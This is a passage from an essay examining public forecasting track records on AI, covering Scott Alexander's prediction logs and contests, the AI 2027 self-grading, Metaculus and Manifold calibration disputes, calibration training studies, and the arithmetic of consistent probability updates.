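The 80% row for 2020 looks worse. If the 22 events had been independent, a calibrated forecaster would have had 14 or fewer successes only about one time in 18. But they weren't independent, and Alexander traced most of his mistakes to two errors: he expected much shorter COVID lockdowns, and he did not foresee a dispute with the *New York Times*, during which he took his blog offline.

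Alexander was reluctant to treat this as an excuse, since a calibrated forecaster is supposed to allow for surprises, but he then found a better argument. If most years are normal, a few are very strange, and nobody can tell beforehand which is coming, a forecaster who is calibrated over the long run should look slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. Alexander was about 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. The argument is sound, but it means that a yearly log is much harder to learn from, because eight lists may contain only one or two strange years, too few to show whether the forecaster has allowed for them correctly.

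Turning low probabilities into high ones can also hide a bias. A forecaster might exaggerate the chance of everything by ten points, so that events given 20% happen 10% of the time and events given 80% happen 70% of the time. The conversion turns the 20% predictions into 80% predictions that the event won't happen, and these come true 90% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, 80% of the combined predictions come true and the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated. Someone who overestimates the chance of every kind of dramatic change could therefore keep a log like Alexander's for years without noticing the bias.

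Only the first 32 of Alexander's 108 predictions for 2021 are about politics, the economy, technology or the pandemic. The rest are about his friends and community, his health, his medical practice and his blog, and he could influence many of them himself. Some predictions overlap, and three were correct because his practice had between 100 and 150 patients at the end of 2021. None of the unredacted predictions in either list is about what AI would be able to do. The logs are good evidence that Alexander means what he says when he gives a probability, but they contain almost no evidence about his judgement of AI.

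### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who blogs about forecasting, has reviewed several of Alexander's lists and thinks calibration is only a small part of making good predictions. An author who writes the questions can choose easy or hard ones, so no score computed from the list can show how well the author predicts.

Mowshowitz's best example comes from the list for 2019, in which Alexander gave four Democrats (Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke) a 20% chance each of leading the party's field at the end of the year. Mowshowitz thought this was sloppy. It gave Biden, a former vice president, the same chance as O'Rourke, a congressman who had narrowly lost one exciting race, and it left only 20% for everyone else, including Elizabeth Warren. Yet anyone who gives four plausible candidates 20% each will look well calibrated if one of them is leading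 at the end of the year.

Mowshowitz also looks for probabilities that are implausible together, which can be done before the outcomes are known. In the same list, Alexander gave Trump a 90% chance of still being president at the end of 2019, but only a 70% chance of leading the prediction markets for the Republican nomination. Together these imply at least a 20% chance that Trump would be in office but not the favourite for his party's nomination, although he had no serious challenger at the time.

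He does think calibration is useful for detecting people who aren't really forecasting. Scott Adams, the cartoonist, used to announce that events were 100% certain in order to persuade people, and a calibration test quickly exposes this. The same test could identify someone who quotes a high p(doom) to show loyalty, if they also gave probabilities for events that others could check.

Alexander replied that Mowshowitz judges forecasts as a trader would, by whether they beat the market price. Alexander thinks most people other than investors, gamblers and experts can accept the market price when there is one. He needs his own probabilities where no market exists, as in early 2020, when no real market was pricing the chance of a global pandemic, or when he wonders whether he would be happier if he quit his job. Calibration is one of the few checks that work in such cases. He also doubted that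 Mowshowitz could judge old forecasts without being influenced by knowing the results. Alexander agreed with most of the criticisms, but couldn't tell whether Mowshowitz had found real mistakes or whether hindsight makes any two people agree more than they would have beforehand.

Extinction by AI resembles the cases Alexander has in mind, because no ordinary market can price it. But good calibration on other questions is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the risk of extinction by AI.

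In 2021, soon after Alexander published his list of predictions, Mowshowitz published his own probabilities for the same questions. A reader later scored both men against prediction markets. The markets scored best, followed by Mowshowitz and then Alexander. The comparison was a little unfair to Alexander, because Mowshowitz had seen his numbers and could choose which to change, while traders could read both men's forecasts. Alexander was "pretty happy" with his year. Mowshowitz was dissatisfied despite his better score, because he had given new coronavirus variants a fair chance of appearing but had not adjusted his other forecasts to account for that.

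### From a personal list to a public contest

For 2022, Alexander invited his readers to answer a common set of questions, so the author could no longer choose easy ones. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reported the results using a logarithmic score. Alexander, who had published prediction lists for eight years, finished at the 54th percentile and called himself "just a forecasting fanboy". Answering 50% to every question would have beaten 11% of the entrants.

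He repeated the contest for 2023 with about 3,300 entrants and fifty questions. The table gives the percentile at which each forecaster or method would have finished, based on the 2022 results and Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 54th | 88th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants' forecasts | 84th | 95th |
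| Prediction markets (mostly Manifold in 2022, all Manifold in 2023) | 99.5th | 89th |
| Metaculus | not compared | 99.5th |

Averaging did well in both years. Averaging only the superforecasters did better, reaching the 97th percentile in 2022 with twelve people. The markets fell from near the top to below the plain average of the entrants, which is a good reason not to rank forecasting methods on one year's results. Alexander's jump from 54th to 88th is just as hard to interpret.

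He also checked whether the winners had been lucky. Five of the fifteen best entrants from 2022 came back the next year, and on average they finished at the 88th percentile. He concluded that most winners have skill at around the 90th percentile and owe the rest of their ranking to luck. The five are a small, self-selected sample, but a few individuals have done well repeatedly. Peter Wildeford, who then helped to run the research organisation Rethink Priorities, came 20th out of 508 in 2022 and 65th in the main section of the 2023 contest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026), he won the 2025 contest against 2,974 others.

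Even when everyone was given the same questions, people could choose which to answer. In 2022, Alexander entered first and let everyone else see his answers, and anyone who skipped a question was automatically given his answer. He noted that this gave the others an advantage over him. One prizewinner said he had skipped every question on which he expected to be average or worse. In 2023, the best entrant who answered all fifty questions came eighth in the main section. Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* that the scoring of the 2023 contest was ambiguous, and a second way of calculating it produced a different list of winners.

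Metaculus took over the contest for 2024. The 2025 edition had 36 questions and $10,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025). Bots came ninth and eleventh. One human participant reports in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* that he had a Brier score of 0.21 on the 32 yes-or-no questions with a definite result, while the crowd's combined forecast scored 0.17. He was closer to the truth than the crowd on only 13 of those questions, yet he came 218th out of 4,557, in the top 5%. (Alexander gives a lower total of 2,975 participants, possibly because the two were reading different leaderboards.) In another contest the same year, with easier questions, he scored 0.12 and the crowd about 0.07. The difference between his two scores is not good evidence that he became better at forecasting, because the crowd's scores differed by about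 as much.

The 2026 edition is still running. Entrants had to submit their forecasts by 17 January, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) lists American politics, AI, international affairs and culture among its subjects. A good overall rank is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI in particular. None of these contests covers anything more than a year away, while most of what people want to know about AI lies at least five years ahead. Alexander has tried longer forecasts on his own, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023) that predicting five years ahead had felt "fifty times harder" than predicting one. Few new trends can appear within a year, so a yearly list is mostly about how existing stories will end. Over five years everything felt so fuzzy that he partly gave up on probabilities with clear resolution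 criteria.

### Logs about AI

Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, the most closely watched forecast of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and far surpass human abilities around the end of 2027. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures, such as scores on standard tests of AI ability, had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they updated the figure to "more like 75%". At 65%, twelve months of the scenario would take about eighteen months, and at 75% they would take sixteen.

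One of the misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. In the scenario, AI agents solve 85% of its problems in mid-2025, but the best released models were solving about 81% by the end of that year.

*AI 2027* deserves credit for a forecast detailed enough to be proved wrong, and for a published grade showing that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. But the grade was self-assigned, and an average pace depends on which measures the grader includes and how much weight each one gets. If revenue grew at 130% of the forecast pace and a test score did not move at all, their equally weighted average would also be 65%. The grade does not test calibration either, because *AI 2027* tells a single story without giving a probability for each event. A forecaster who gave the story a 50% chance of coming true would get the same 65% as one who gave it 5%. Rodney Brooks's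 predictions with dates attached have the same weakness.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters at Hypermind to predict the best results on four machine-learning benchmarks in each of the next four years. They gave a full probability distribution for each answer. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, and the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual result was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%.

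Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been right and the four benchmarks independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time. But the benchmarks were not independent, since both surprises came from large language models. Progress on a third benchmark, for resistance to deliberately misleading images, was slower than expected. Steinhardt admitted that his own predictions would have been worse. When he first saw the forecast for MATH in 2025, he thought it was aggressive. Because he had published the forecast, he could later measure the forecasters' error exactly and, by implication, his own.

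Individuals' logs are usually less exact. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a member of the online forum LessWrong gave letter grades to a list of predictions, many of them about AI. The list has dates but no probabilities. The member gave a D− to the prediction that AI would regularly fool an ordinary judge in a ten-minute conversation by the end of 2022, and an F to the prediction that by the end of 2023 it would be able to pick up a randomly chosen computer game and win an achievement in it most of the time. The trivial prediction "The sun rises and the sun falls" earned an A+, the same grade as the prediction that companies would start replacing many customer-support workers with AI in 2024.

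Grading the predictions in public improved the record, but only because some forum readers checked the grades and judged more strictly than the author. The author had predicted that someone linked to the rationalist or effective altruist movements would commit a serious crime in order to slow AI development, and claimed an A because of killings by a group known as the Zizians. Commenters pointed out that the victims had nothing to do with AI and that the motives seemed to be money and escaping arrest, so the author lowered the grade to D+. Another reader disputed the A+ for a prediction that AI would be able to write a book from about a page of prompting by 2023. The evidence was a novella whose text came mostly from AI, but a human author had guided the work over several months. The author left that grade unchanged.

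The author concluded that AI had advanced more slowly than the list assumed. *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress, while Steinhardt's forecasters greatly underestimated it in mathematics. These examples cover different years and measures and aren't a random sample, so they don't establish a general bias in either direction. They do show that both people who follow AI closely and professional forecasters can be badly wrong about its progress only a year or two ahead.

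### Practising calibration

The author of a yearly log gets feedback once a year. Calibration exercises give faster feedback because they use questions whose answers are already known. In the simplest version, a person answers a trivia question, such as which of two rivers is longer, and says how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100%. After a few hundred answers, a graph shows how often they were right at each level of confidence.

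In another version, participants answer with a range. For example, they might give two years between which they are 90% sure Isaac Newton published his *Principia*. About eighteen out of twenty such ranges should contain the true answer, but most beginners get far fewer right because their ranges are too narrow.

People in the rationalist and effective altruist movements have built several apps for practising calibration. The philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy paid for one with thousands of questions, which the website Clearer Thinking offers for free. Surveys of LessWrong readers have also included trivia questions that ask for a confidence level. Some readers have turned Scott Alexander's prediction lists into exercises as well. *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions* (2021) records one set of estimates made from a copy of his list without the probabilities, and a second set made after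 looking at other people's answers. The estimate that Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 50% started at 73% and rose to 75% after a look at Alexander's answer of 80%. The rating turned out to be below 50%. Recording both numbers separates the forecaster's own judgement from the influence of other people's answers.

Psychologists have studied such training for more than fifty years. In experiments at Harvard in the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true answer only 2% of the time, but the ranges missed about 40% of the time. After the students saw their results and answered new questions, the miss rate fell to about 20%, still ten times the target rate.

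Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published a more intensive study in 1980. Participants judged 200 questions in each of eleven sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. This suggests that an evening with a calibration app may help, but that years of further practice may add little.

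### Whether training improves real forecasts

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested their participants on other tasks. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, even though all of them involved estimating probabilities. Forecasts of real events differ from trivia in more important ways. The answer to a trivia question already exists, each question is separate from the next, and the main skill is judging how well one remembers the answer. Someone forecasting AI progress has to estimate how fast things will change, and one mistaken assumption can spoil every forecast at once, as Mowshowitz's did in 2021.

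Experience within a field may therefore improve calibration more than trivia questions do. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, and they find out every day whether they were right, but nobody can get that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence because it tested the effect of training on forecasts of real political events. It randomly assigned some participants to less than an hour of training in probability, which covered looking up how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates, and avoiding common biases. In each of the four years, the trained participants' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained participants. That is a useful gain from such short training, but the course taught forecasting methods as well as calibration, so the gain may not come from calibration alone.

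In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) question whether it was a gain in foresight. They reanalysed 414,168 scores that 9,694 of the project's forecasters had earned on 498 questions. The ordinary Brier score in this tournament averages a forecaster's daily errors from the day of their first forecast, so a person can do better by waiting. On a question open for 100 days, someone who first forecasts 95% on day 90, when the answer is nearly obvious, will usually get a better score than someone who said 70% on the first day and worked up to 95% as the evidence came in.

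Schuler and colleagues compared this score with several that account for timing. One of these, the mean daily Brier score, fills in the days before a person's first forecast with the group's average forecast. The score they recommend treats a missing forecast on a yes-or-no question as 50% and weights each day in proportion to its number, so the hundredth day counts a hundred times as much as the first. They reason that events become easier to predict as information arrives, so a late error is a sign of worse foresight than an early one.

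Training and working in a team each had a small association with better results on the ordinary score, but no detectable association with results on the scores that depended on timing. Teams of superforecasters did better on every score, and their lead was largest on the one that Schuler and colleagues recommend. The differences in skill between forecasters therefore appear under all of these scoring rules, but the benefit of an hour's training may depend on which rule is used.

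Schuler and colleagues' preferred score suits warnings poorly. On a question lasting 100 days, the last 50 days carry three quarters of the weight, but a government that might have to prevent a disaster needs a good forecast early on. This weighting doesn't explain the result, however, because the benefit of training also disappeared under the mean daily score, which counts every day equally. Statistical power is a more serious concern. The researchers tested 29 variables, so they used 99.92% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95% to avoid false positives. They could easily have missed a small real benefit, and they say only that training "may not" improve foresight as they define it.

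In Alexander's 2022 contest, users of LessWrong, a site that teaches its readers to think in probabilities and test their calibration, did not do significantly better than the other entrants. Nobody knows how many of them had practised, so the result is not a direct test of training. But if years of reading and talking about calibration greatly improved forecasts of real events, the LessWrong users would probably have done clearly better.

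### How many people keep a log

Nobody seems to have counted how many people in the AI safety community keep a public, graded record of their forecasts, but a few have written about theirs. Besides those already described, the blogger at Bayesian Investor graded a list from 2018 in *5 Year Predictions* (2023) and judged that he had done a bit worse than Alexander. Others may keep private records, which help the forecaster but which an audience can't check.

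Most of the thousands of people who entered the contests were general readers of a popular blog, and answering fifty questions one January does not amount to keeping a prediction log. Most people who state a p(doom) in interviews have not published shorter-term forecasts alongside it either. If they defend the number by saying that others can hold forecasters to account, a listener could reasonably ask to see their other forecasts.

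## What the Metaculus and Manifold records show about AI

Forecasting platforms have much larger public records than any individual does. Metaculus and Manifold have each resolved thousands of questions, many of them about AI, and anyone can look up the probability the site showed at a given time. But these probabilities combine many people's opinions, and the two sites combine them differently.

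### From many forecasts to one

On Metaculus, people enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The site scores each person and pools everyone's forecasts into a "Community Prediction", giving recent forecasts more weight. As Wilson and Bash of Metaculus explain, the site takes the median for yes-or-no questions and averages the probability distributions people submit for numerical ones. In 2023 the site also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result away from 50%. That adjustment can make sense because if several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, someone with all the evidence would probably go higher.

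Manifold runs a market in play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When the price is 0.40, a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 0.20 mana per share, so they buy, which raises the price. The site treats the current price as the probability. In theory, good forecasters accumulate mana and gain more influence over prices. However, users can also buy mana or earn it by writing popular questions, and one rich trader can hold a market with little trading at almost any price. Users generally decide the outcomes of their own questions, though moderators can overrule them.

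### The "near chance" dispute

A March 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, cited Brier scores from Metaculus's track-record page. Averaged over the time each question was open, the Community Prediction scored 0.126 across all subjects but 0.237 in the AI category. The post called the AI result close to random, since always predicting 50% earns 0.25. It also reported that the Metaculus Prediction scored a much better 0.168 in the same category. That was little help to the public at the time because Metaculus did not show the Metaculus Prediction while a question was open, as a defender of Manifold later pointed out.

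Metaculus replied that the 0.237 score covered only a small subset of its AI questions. It pooled four overlapping categories and found 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Its staff then simulated random outcomes for these questions many times, assuming that the community's average probability on each was exactly right. Even with perfect calibration, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

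Suppose, for simplicity, that all 64 forecasts were either 25% or 75%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a score of about 0.19, and bad luck would make it worse than 0.207 about 24% of the time, close to Metaculus's own result. If each answer were a coin toss unrelated to the forecast, the expected score would be 0.31. A score of 0.207 or better would then come up less than once in a thousand tries, so the crowd's forecasts were almost certainly better than chance.

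How much it knew is another matter. A calibrated forecaster may know very little, so the simulation doesn't answer the critic by itself. A tougher opponent than a coin is someone who knows how often AI questions resolve "yes" and nothing else. In the March analysis that was 36.5% of the time, and a constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232. The original 0.237 is slightly worse than that, and Metaculus's 0.207 is about a tenth better. (The samples differ somewhat, and nobody knew the 36.5% beforehand.)

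Sixty-four questions are too few to determine the size of the advantage. In the simplified case, a measured score of 0.207 is compatible with a long-run score from about 0.15 to 0.26. The real range is wider because AI questions are rarely independent. The crowd probably forecast AI less accurately than other subjects, possibly because the AI questions were harder, as Metaculus suspected.

Metaculus beat its baseline by more on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions. It scored the 88 numerical questions by turning each forecast into a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("below 40", "below 41" and so on) and averaging the Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range. That is a 44% improvement, compared with 17% over always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions. But an even spread is easy to beat if the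 question's writer allowed a range full of implausible values.

The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse here, at 0.103. A staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and that the adjustment that helped on yes-or-no questions had made this worse. When a reader cited a conflict of interest and asked for the data and code, the staff member pointed to the site's public data feed and offered to share the code, which he described as a mess.

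### Forecasts made a year ahead

An average over a question's whole life includes its last days, when the outcome is easy to predict. The March post therefore also measures the forecasts at fixed times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
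| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

A year before AI questions resolved, the community's forecasts scored about as well as always saying 50% would have. This result is the most damaging one in the dispute, but also one of the least reliable, because it rests on 13 questions. By the same simplified calculation as before, the long-run score could be anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.39. The table also doesn't show the same forecasts improving as the answer approached, because its rows cover different questions, and only those that stayed open for a year can appear in the last row.

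The Metaculus Prediction's 0.107 on the same 13 questions is just as hard to trust. If it were reliable, it would mean that the crowd had good information about AI a year ahead and that this information was lost in a plain median. The three-year horizon had only one AI question.

### Too fast or too slow

Readers could correct for forecasters who consistently expect too much or too little of AI. The first attempt to find such a bias, in July 2021, used 64 resolved Metaculus questions of all types (a different 64 from those in the later dispute). Forecasters had expected about 17 of 41 yes-or-no developments to happen, and 11 did. If their probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been only about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. On 16 numerical questions, the errors were evenly divided between too fast and too slow, but only two answers fell inside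 the forecasters' middle 50% range, when about eight should have. Overconfidence was therefore a clearer fault than optimism.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, of which 69 had resolved. He looked at where each true value fell in the forecast distribution. For an unbiased forecaster, these positions are spread evenly from bottom to top, as they were over the tournament as a whole. They were uneven within particular subjects because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

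Prieto doubts that the measures can support the conclusion that AI was improving faster than expected while its effects on the world lagged behind. One measure was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the paper counts may follow the calendar of academic conferences. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT was released.

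Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" in the tournament, because about 70% of its final forecasts were better than an even spread. He found that forecasts were no less accurate when the answer came two years after a question closed than when it came within a year. A critic defending Metaculus replied that it was unfair to compare these final forecasts with those on the rest of the site, because questions there rarely close a year before the answer arrives.

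The date of data collection can also create a bias. Questions with distant deadlines can usually close early only if the answer is yes, so any collection of resolved questions contains too many events that came early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the problem with 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of these events were scheduled to resolve after the data were collected, but the paper warns that including them could misrepresent the forecasters' calibration.

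AI questions are especially prone to this. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), the Metaculus user qumeric asked about an international programming contest for school pupils. The community predicted 28 November 2025, and the question resolved as 3 February 2025, nearly ten months earlier. That counts as underestimating the speed of progress, but the question could have stayed open until 2079, and similar questions on which AI is running late aren't counted yet because they haven't resolved. The 2021 analyst noticed the same thing. Six of seven resolved date questions had come early, but only two of the five events that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then had occurred.

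A survey with a fixed deadline avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They are not the Metaculus or Manifold crowd, but their answers are a more recent check on which way forecasters err.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
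|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

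The forecasters underestimated revenue and scores on Cybench and OSWorld, and overestimated public concern and scores on SWE-bench. The revenue error is partly due to the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

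These results don't give readers a simple correction to apply. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, but they overestimated the SWE-bench score. On economic measures, Prieto found slight overestimates that may have been due to chance, whereas the 2025 group underestimated revenue by almost half.

### Manifold's bias towards "yes"

Manifold claims to be very well calibrated, with forecasts on average within 4 percentage points. This is a claim about calibration, so it doesn't mean that any single price is within 4 points of the right probability. In December 2025 Manifold reported an overall Brier score of 0.174 on its calibration page and described anything between 0.1 and 0.2 as very good, but that rating means little without knowing what share of the questions resolved yes.

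An independent analysis from 2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, covered the site's resolved yes-or-no markets, except those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Three days after a market opened, the price of "yes" was on average about 8 percentage points too high. The excess was about 6 points halfway through and 1 point three days before resolution. Part of the excess came from 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved "yes".

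The analysis also gives a skill score for each topic, which measures how much better the prices were than a constant forecast of the topic's base rate. A score of 0 means the prices were no better than that forecast, and 1 means they were perfect.

| Topic | Markets | Resolved "yes" | Skill after 3 days | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
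| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The Manifold analysis covers more than 4,000 AI markets, so small samples are much less of a problem than in the Metaculus dispute. Early prices on AI were only somewhat informative, and those on AI safety were less so. Across all subjects, early prices in markets that took a year or more to resolve added almost no information beyond the base rate. Many AI markets are about whether a system will do something by a certain date, so the bias towards "yes" may mean that traders expect too much too soon from AI. However, the analysis doesn't measure the bias for AI separately.

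These figures are provisional. A reader pointed out that choosing markets by their eventual number of traders and lifespan uses information that nobody can have when a market is three days old. The author agreed, tried to fix the analysis, found it surprisingly difficult, and decided to withdraw the post.

### Comparing the two platforms

One critic of Manifold compared its Brier score of 0.168 with Metaculus's 0.111. The comparison has little value because the two sites host different questions. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve "no", so someone who always predicted a 30% chance of "yes" would score 0.21. On Manifold, about 36% of questions resolve "yes", so someone who always predicted 36% would score 0.23.

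The time of measurement matters even more. In 2023, Metaculus's score across all subjects was 0.126 when averaged over each question's life and 0.092 when measured at resolution. Changing this setting on a platform's track-record page could make its score look about a quarter better with no change in its forecasts.

A Metaculus employee made a fairer comparison in 2023, using 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. He scored both sites over the same period for each question. Metaculus had the better average score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the questions were independent. But many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine, the person who ran the bot had picked them by personal preference, and Metaculus usually had far more forecasters. Manifold has also changed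 since then, and the result is weak evidence of how well either site forecasts AI.

A hobbyist who goes by wasabipesto has extended this method to several platforms. He was reluctant to publish overall scores on his first site, *Calibration City*, because the platforms' questions were too different, so he built a second site that matches equivalent questions. In 2025, when the second site had 931 linked markets, no platform was best at everything, though Metaculus led on scientific topics.

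More recent general figures for Metaculus are also good. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the community scored 0.084 on 568 resolved questions, while three AI models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The community's score on the 64 matched questions was also 0.084, by coincidence. The 568 questions cover many subjects, so the result doesn't update the disputed 2023 record on AI questions.

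### Whose record it is

A platform's record measures the accuracy of its aggregate forecasts. If a campaigner quotes Metaculus's probability that some AI law will pass, the site's past accuracy is a reason to take the number seriously, but it doesn't support the campaigner's personal p(doom) of, say, 30%.

Even the aggregate forecast applies only to the question as written. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that Metaculus's criteria for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, set a lower bar than many common definitions. The forecasters could therefore be right about the date and the public could still misunderstand what they had predicted.

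Both sites keep records for individual users, but few people who state a p(doom) cite one. Such records can also be unstable. The forecaster behind Entropic Thoughts came 2nd of 838 in a Metaculus tournament at the end of 2023 and 552nd of 709 in the next quarter. Experts on AI safety joined top Metaculus forecasters on a series of AI questions in 2019 and 2020. Prieto found no sign of bias in the 34 questions that had resolved, but he graded the group's combined forecasts, not each expert's.

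The AI Digest survey came closer to testing the people whose warnings are in dispute. Three quarters of its respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform human workers at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The high scorers named by Epoch AI include Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of scored forecasts did not show which group to believe.

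## Changing a stated probability in public

Scoring has to wait for outcomes, but readers can check at any time whether a forecaster's successive numbers fit together. Writers can also revise a forecast made in words, by going from "unlikely" to "likely" or by explaining why an argument no longer convinces them. So people who defend stated probabilities are not literally right when they claim, as they often do, that a forecaster can update a number but not a hedge. But someone whose credence rises from 1% to 10% can keep saying "AI could cause a catastrophe".

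A forecast with a date but no probability can hide a change in confidence. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it were more precise and puts its chance of coming true at about 6%. If the writer later lowers that to 3%, readers will know how far the writer's view has moved, whereas Anthropic may not have to change its forecast's wording if it becomes half as confident.

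Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a weakness that risk estimates can change. They point out that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament might produce different estimates if someone repeated it. Hickman replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because a risk estimate should change as evidence arrives. She is right about changes that follow evidence, but people can also change their estimates because their mood has changed.

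### Today's number and tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster expects some news, which will come with probability q. Their credence in a catastrophe will be p₁ if it comes and p₀ if it doesn't. Their credence today, p, should then be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

A forecaster who expects their AI risk probability to be higher later, on average, has a reason to raise it now.

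Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack that also shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the probability of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. Even if the sceptic would drop to zero without an attack, these figures imply a probability today of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated one. The sceptic can make the numbers consistent by raising today's estimate to at least one in 100,000, by giving the attack no more than a 0.1% chance, or by moving no higher than one in 10,000 after it.

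Hickman does not mention the conflict, and she calls the sceptic's change "a 10x update" although the factor is 1,000. She uses the example to show that people who expect an event react to it less. Her own numbers are coherent. She starts at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would rise to 10.2% if it happened, so she should fall to 9.2% if it didn't.

If the sceptic had used words instead of numbers, they might have said that the risk is negligible, that such an attack is very unlikely, and that it would be worrying if it happened. These remarks sound sensible together, and no reader could have found the problem. The sceptic may have meant "one in a million" only as a figure of speech for "negligible". If so, the arithmetic exposes loose wording rather than a contradiction in the sceptic's beliefs, but it still leads to a better number.

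The check requires forecasters to say beforehand how they would react to events, which few do. Hickman suggests asking, for example, how someone's estimate would change if China seized Taiwan's chip manufacturing. Without such commitments, it is hard to say who should change their mind. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Such a person has little reason to change their predicted date when a model scores higher on a benchmark than everyone forecast.

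### Predictable changes of mind

Joe Carlsmith, then working on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better model came out, even if they could have predicted the improvement. His *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) derives a limit on such changes from the averaging rule. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will later be x times as high, because a greater chance would by itself bring the average above today's number. So someone at 1% should think there is less than a 50% chance that they will ever go above 2%, and at most a 10% chance that they will ever reach 10%. Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

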